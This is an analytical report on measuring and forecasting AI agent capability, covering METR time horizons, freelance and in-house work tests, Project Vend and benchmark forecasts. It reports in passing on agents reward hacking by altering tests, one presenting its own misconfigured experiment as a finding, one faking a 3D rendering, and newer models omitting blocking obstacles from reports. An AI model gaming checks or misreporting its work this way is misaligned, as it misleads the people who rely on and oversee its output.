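Since March 2025, forecasters of AI agents have had a measured series to extend, which forecasters of driverless cars lacked. That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published task time horizons for models going back to 2019. Models were improving fast on standard tests, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as assisting an executive remotely. Agents seemed able to do single steps but struggled to string many together, so METR decided to measure how long a task they could complete.

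### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

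An agent then attempts each task several times (six, in METR's current procedure), and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

T₅₀ is the 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives a success rate of one half when t equals T₅₀. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20 percent of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

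The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up since 2024. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because the data show no slowdown, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

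The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends working alone. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. For longer tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

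### The horizon in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new time horizon estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old error ranges. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of 7 a year, compared with 3.3 if it doubles every seven months.

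METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing an account in The Information.

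The table shows how the horizon has grown. The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), those for Anthropic's two Claude models from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from Faisal.

| Model | When METR added it | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
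| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

These numbers are much less certain than they look. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 129 days, going from the low end to the high end would take about 15 months. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model completed nearly all the tasks in the set. That left too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The set also had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time.

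### How reliable is an agent with a 16-hour horizon?

For most jobs, an agent has to succeed much more than half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its chance of success then falls in the same way as the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50 percent horizon is its half-life:

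chance of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the formula for accumulating errors, pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. To find the longest task it can complete with probability s, we solve for t:

t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/s)

By this calculation, an agent that completes 16-hour jobs (two days' work) half the time would complete 80 percent of jobs that take about 5.2 hours (16 × 0.322). It would reach 99 percent success only on jobs of about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours) or less.

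The real figures are probably worse than the half-life formula predicts. For GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, the formula gives 44 minutes at 80 percent success, but METR estimated 25. For o3, the formula gives 30 minutes and METR estimated 20. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the rate falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do worse than the formula predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and better on longer ones.

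Hamilton used a formula with one more parameter, K:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^K)

If K is 1, this is Ord's original model, and if K is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. GPT-5's two horizons imply a K of about 0.67. The table applies GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons to an agent with a 16-hour horizon, using both Hamilton's formula and METR's logistic curve.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (K = 0.67) | Logistic curve |
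|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 57 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The three formulas give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of eight, and METR doesn't have the data to tell which is right. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99 percent horizon accurately. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, since an agent can fail only one task in a hundred and still reach 99 percent.

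METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at about the same speed. If so, agents that complete 16-hour tasks half the time would take about two to three years to reach 99 percent. Their 50 percent horizon would have to grow 69-fold with a constant failure rate, or about 570-fold with a K of 0.67, which is between 6 and 9 doublings at 3.6 months each. Most of the wait for a dependable agent could therefore come after the first impressive success, as Karpathy argued about driverless cars.

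Failures also depend on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had the same result six times in a row. Differences between tasks can also explain why the failure rate falls as an attempt goes on. Agents fail early on the hardest tasks, so the attempts that get further are mostly at easier ones.

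This is useful to an employer who can identify the tasks an agent always completes, because the agent may be dependable on those even if its average performance is poor. But retrying helps only with the tasks in the middle third.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a large body of code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee would probably need less time.

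Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as an environment that changes during the task or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner ones. This is METR's best reply to the objection that clean tasks exaggerate the trend. However, even the messier tasks were tidy compared with most jobs, so the evidence covers only part of the range of messiness in real work.

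METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain because it is badly organized.

Automatic scoring also allows reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend, such as changing the test instead of fixing the program. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs to be illegitimate. If an agent appeared to succeed on half of these tasks, its true rate would be 42 percent or lower. METR looks for such runs and corrects their scores, so only the reward hacking that its reviewers miss inflates the published horizons. The reviewers may miss more of it as tasks get longer and harder to check.

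The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR used automatically scored tasks meant to show how well agents could help with AI research. Ord notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, also needs automatic scoring. The trend therefore comes from the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons in every field grew tenfold a year, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter than another's would be only two years behind it.

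But AI may not improve equally fast in every field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. Those three focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth measure had only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch AI could have missed a change in it.

The trend also depends on what researchers allow a model to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Under this rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. Much of the fast growth in METR's tests therefore seems to depend on letting models reason at length and use tools.

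METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

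These results show that models are behind people at two kinds of open-ended work, but not how fast they are catching up. To measure that, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have human judges score the work consistently over the years.

### Uncertain human times

The time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks as well as on how AI agents perform. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, even if it comes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

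The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also uses only the times of people who succeed, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the latest rate it would shift a predicted date by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it could change the doubling time itself. This could happen if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

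*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much an agent's measured horizon can depend on the human times. It defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the curve for people, who also fail more often on long tasks. With METR's existing human results, Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with people, and the curves crossed at about 845,000 years. If better-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes. Yet this change moved the estimated date at which models match people only from early to late 2026.

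The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slight improvement in a model can look like a large one if its horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes.

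Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to extrapolating the trend to real work. At 80 percent success, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, because the METR figures were estimated from models' scores on another index rather than measured. METR also warns that horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. A constant gap would only delay a forecast, but Naam reports that this one is growing. If that continues, the METR trend will become steadily worse at predicting what agents can do in a laboratory.

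### Fixed tests and falling prices

Other measurements show equally rapid progress. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark, and Tier 4 contains its most difficult problems. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, and scores rose several-fold within a year.

This is strong evidence that models have become much better at mathematics with checkable answers, but it is a poor basis for a trend forecast because a score can't go above 100 percent. Once models reach the top, researchers need a harder test, and they can't combine its scores with the old ones in a single series. An early score also doesn't show when models will reach the top. If the best score was 5 percent, the other problems could have been slightly too hard or far too hard.

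Prices have no such ceiling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

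The rate at which costs fall varies widely around the average of 13-fold a year. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. A forecaster who applied the average to a two-year-old level of performance would therefore expect costs to fall much faster than they usually do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

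Two readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised further problems. Nils Lehr suggested that some of the fall may come from investors letting AI companies sell at a loss. The other, called Mira, expected the cost of finished, open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because it also includes retries, checks and paying someone to sign off the result. If a task needs $10 of computing and $50 of a reviewer's time, making the computing free lowers the total by only a sixth.

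### How far these trends resemble transistor counts

The price series most closely matches the trends that forecasters have extended successfully. It has a clear unit and holds the quality of the product fixed, much as price per watt does for solar panels. But it covers only a few years, and Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies also have noisier costs.

Like the transistor count, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially at a regular pace, with a doubling time that stays about the same under reasonable changes to the analysis. Developers are also deliberately working to improve programming and mathematics, which may keep progress in those areas steady, as the chip industry's roadmaps did for transistors.

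But counting components is much simpler than estimating a horizon. Anyone who counts the components on a chip will get about the same number, and a doubling always means the same thing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no benchmark has a unit that always represents the same improvement in ability. An hour is a consistent unit of human time, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that it doesn't consistently measure difficulty for AI.

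In 1975, Moore could also forecast a slowdown because he knew where the growth came from. Kwa and colleagues attribute longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed or how much further each can improve. The doubling time has already fallen from seven months to less than four, and we can't tell from the horizon data alone how long the faster growth will last.

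Moore's curve and METR's time horizons differ most in how well they predict uses. Manufacturers could read the rough date of the next memory chip from Moore's curve, but an accounting firm can't tell from a 40-hour time horizon when it could use an agent. It would also need to know how many of its tasks resemble METR's, how often the agent may fail, and who will notice when it does.

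## AI agents in real work

An accounting firm would learn more by giving agents some of its own work and grading the results as it would an employee's. Epoch AI did this with its own work in autumn 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six AI models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, studying AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

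The score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements for its staff that the work met, so 100 percent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Epoch AI's November results for newer models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points higher. These two models score about the same on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, so the index does not show this difference.

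No model met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models met the lower standard of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model that scores 65 percent may have done less than 65 percent of the work, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who didn't know the experiment well could have believed that finding. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

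Epoch AI's eleven tasks are a small sample from one research group, but the standard was realistic. The group removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried agents on his own job, and they failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

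### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

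Human judges compare each agent's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, Manus had the highest rate, at 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reports rates of 2.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.

Nine months later the best rate was more than six times as high. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

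| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the July score as 16.1 percent rather than 15.8 percent, a negligible difference. Fable 5 is several versions behind Fable 5.2, so either score probably understates what agents could do by December 2026.

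Some of the increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came from a better setup rather than better models. The three newest models in the table had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents rarely look critically at their own work. An employer could use the same setup, so the scores are still a reasonable measure of what agents can deliver.

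Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. An agent's task time horizon would therefore be almost no help in predicting which freelance projects were at risk.

The cost was also less favourable than it looks. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget on all 240 projects, each of the 38 acceptable ones would have cost about $950, compared with an average of about $580 for a professional. The actual cost was lower because many projects came in under budget, and the price of computing is falling fast. But someone also has to pick out the 38 acceptable projects from the 240.

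### Checking the work

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that checking with an AI agent that opened both pieces of work in the right programs and judged them. The center adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. The agent then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8 percent and people accepted 8.33 percent.

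For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and render realistic pictures from the model. Instead, it delivered a crude model and made the good-looking picture separately with an image generator. A judge can discover this only by opening the model and looking at it from several sides, which is the kind of computer use agents are still worst at. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but a client can't yet rely on it to decide which work to pay for.

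In November 2026, Epoch AI also found that models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that uses one agent to check another may therefore get a favourable report on poor work.

If people do the checking, we can estimate when it is worth delegating a job. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a job, an agent succeeds with probability p, and a person needs r hours to check the result. If a person has to redo every failed job from the start, delegating takes r + (1 − p)T hours of human time on average. This is less than T only if

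r < pT

If an agent succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, a person can spend at most 17 minutes checking its work on the median freelance project, which takes 11.5 hours. The limit rises to about an hour and 50 minutes at a 15.8 percent success rate, and to nearly six hours at 50 percent. So an agent that fails most of the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check, as pictures often are. These limits are too low when a person can repair a failed attempt, and too high when the checker misses a mistake that a client later finds.

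### A shop with an AI manager

Unlike a freelance project, which ends when the client accepts it, a manager's job is ongoing, and early mistakes affect later work. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, restocked the shelves.

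The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. For a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

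Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. It had switched the shop's agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. The models were better, but Anthropic also credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a figure. A second agent, added as the shop's chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

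The Wall Street Journal tried a similar agent in its newsroom that year. Reporters set out to manipulate it and persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. Most shops have easier customers, but an agent that anyone can write to is likely to encounter some people who try to manipulate it.

The trials are single cases with no human shopkeeper for comparison, and the models are more than a year old. They are still useful because they reveal mistakes that would not show up in a test with a fixed end, such as a habit of giving discounts that ruined the business even though no single discount would count as a failure.

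### The developer trials

Software developers were among the first to use AI for much of their daily work. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers supplied 246 tasks from mature projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools from February to June of that year, mainly an editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet built in.

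In one trial, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Domenic, one of the participants, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as a slowdown of 2 to 40 percent. The trial shows fairly convincingly that AI slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

The result applies to experts using AI tools on code they knew very well, not to agents working on their own. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from the tools. The most lasting finding is about the developers' beliefs. It suggests that surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could be wrong even about whether it saves any.

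METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

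Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that many posts wrongly presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 percent speedup. METR had estimated that figure for developers who returned from the first trial, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a slowdown. The developers' refusal is evidence that they valued the tools more than before. It doesn't show how much faster they had become, because the first group badly misjudged its own speed. The 19 percent slowdown also doesn't show how the agents of late 2026 affect developers' speed, and nobody has successfully repeated the trial with them.

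### How often people step in

People who supervise an AI agent play the same role as the remote assistants who help Waymo's cars. They answer the agent's questions, approve risky steps and take over when it goes wrong. How often they have to step in is a better measure of autonomy than how long the agent can run, because an agent can spend hours on the wrong approach.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which analysed the use of its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1 percent of these stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. This growth was smooth across model releases, so part of it probably came from users trusting the agent with bigger jobs.

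Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 that December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These staff know the agent unusually well, so the trend may not hold for other users. Even 3.3 interventions per session is a lot compared with Waymo's cars, which stopped for remote assistance about four times in 100 rides. A session isn't the same as a ride, and some interventions are just users changing their minds, but the agents were clearly much further from working alone.

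Other users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted about 9 percent of stretches of work, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step in advance to watching for trouble. Counting only interruptions would make the agent look less autonomous with experienced users, even though they supervised it more loosely.

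On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are useful only if they come at the right moments, the same condition Koopman set for driverless cars.

Loose supervision also depends on the agent reporting its problems honestly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A manager who read only the final report would think the job was complete. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the problem may be fairly easy to treat. Still, the results show that a newer model can need more careful checking afterwards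 even when it needs less help with the work.

Research agents have a similar problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes some of the best AI agents, published a chart of how far it has automated its own work on AI. It still reported 0 percent of that work at Level 5, the top level. Narayanan finds the definition of Level 5 unclear but takes it to mean that AI can do a task without people, which is less than an AI that builds its own successor.

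### Work that a program can check

Agents did best in these studies when the goal was precise. In Epoch AI's study, the leading models did well at programming and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The table shows the same difference in purpose-built tests. Its percentages measure different things, so only the general pattern is comparable.

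| Task | Model and date | Result | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild existing programs from scratch, working for up to weeks | Best model, mid-2026 | 56% | A program |
| Win the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 98% of games | The rules of the game |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% accepted | People |
| Match a new training method from a human paper | Recent frontier models, October 2026 | At most 15% of its gain | Measured performance |
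| Design a test of AI that METR would use | Frontier models, November 2026 | None useful | People |

The result on training methods doesn't fit a simple division between work that programs can check and work that they can't. Owen and Bye describe a test in which agents had to invent a method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The researchers could measure the improvement exactly, and the agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The agents still got no more than 15 percent of the way to matching the paper's method. An exact measure isn't enough if each attempt is slow and expensive and the hard part is having the right idea. The test used only one paper, so another might have been easier to match.

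The program-building result comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July, which also describes a test of whether models improve at a complex board game with repeated play. Epoch AI saw little evidence that they did. This could partly explain why models struggle with real jobs, since a new employee who makes a cluttered chart in the first week will usually have learned the house style by the tenth.

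### A growing chasm or a short delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani write that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They agree that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think most tests of whether AI could automate AI research exaggerate how close that is, because the tests use tasks with easily checked answers. When their own project had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers.

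One reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning is easier to use where a computer can mark the attempts, as Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) also notes. A human expert can mark perhaps a few dozen research proposals in a week. Unless developers find a faster way to mark them, models will keep improving faster at work that computers can check.

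Naam's figures from inside OpenAI fell further behind METR's trend between June and October 2026, which suggests that the gap is growing. But four months at one company is a short record, and research at OpenAI is probably messier than most office work.

The case for a short delay begins with the rapid improvement in open-ended results. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where human clients' standards, not a program, determine which projects count, rose more than sixfold in nine months. The best average on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65 to 82 percent between October and November 2026. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points in about a month, though OpenAI's leading model gained none. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, also thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and finds them harder to describe (*Fable 5.2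 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

Steady improvement can look like no progress if we count only complete successes, as in DARPA's desert races. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65 percent of the time passes the whole task about 1 percent of the time. If its rate on each requirement rises to 82 percent, it passes the task about 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent of the time.

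A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail, so "no model passed" doesn't mean "no model is close". But requirements aren't equally hard, and the ones still missing are likely to be those that need the most judgement. A model that only ever meets the same eight of ten requirements scores 80 percent and never passes. Hong and colleagues saw some of this in models that could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

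The two sides may also mean different things by a "gap", either a difference in task length or a delay in time. Suppose agents can do 40-hour tasks in programming and 24-minute tasks in open-ended research, and both lengths grow tenfold a year. In the first year the difference grows from about 40 hours to about 400, but research stays two years behind. To show that the delay is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need evidence that agents improve more slowly at open-ended work. Naam's figures suggest this, whereas the Remote Labor Index shows rapid progress. However, much freelance work comes with a clear brief and is less open-ended than research.

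AI could also shorten the delay by speeding up AI research. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But faster research might not improve judgement if it mostly produced more of the training that works on checkable tasks.

Narayanan argues that people would still be needed even if agents could do every task we can specify. He thinks people would still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His example is software, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users are getting better programs. This is evidence that writing code was only part of the job. It is weaker evidence about the future, because deciding what to build next was also once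 too vague to give to a machine, and an agent that asks good questions may need fewer written instructions.

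## How forecasts about AI itself have scored

Forecasters have to estimate how soon agents will manage open-ended work, and we can now check some of their recent forecasts about AI. Since 2021, people have made forecasts with specific dates for AI's test scores, the single tasks it would manage, the whole jobs it would do and how widely people would use it. The early forecasters underestimated test scores, although the history of household robots and driverless cars would lead us to expect mostly overestimates.

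### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2022) gives the first year's results.

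| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Much too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Too low |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Too low |
| Recognizing pictures altered to fool a program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |

The best MATH score at the start of the contest was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They had forecast a score just over 50 percent for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, and a model reached that level three years early.

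Part of this error was bad luck, because the 50.3 percent result came out on the day of the deadline. Hypermind also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

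AI improved more slowly than forecast on only one test, which measures whether a program can handle input designed to make it fail. Handling such input is closer to working reliably in an open environment than passing an exam is. One benchmark in one year is weak evidence, but the result fits the history of driverless cars.

The forecasts for the second year, 2023, were better. Steinhardt's review compares several groups, including users of the open forecasting site Metaculus, and Steinhardt himself. The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

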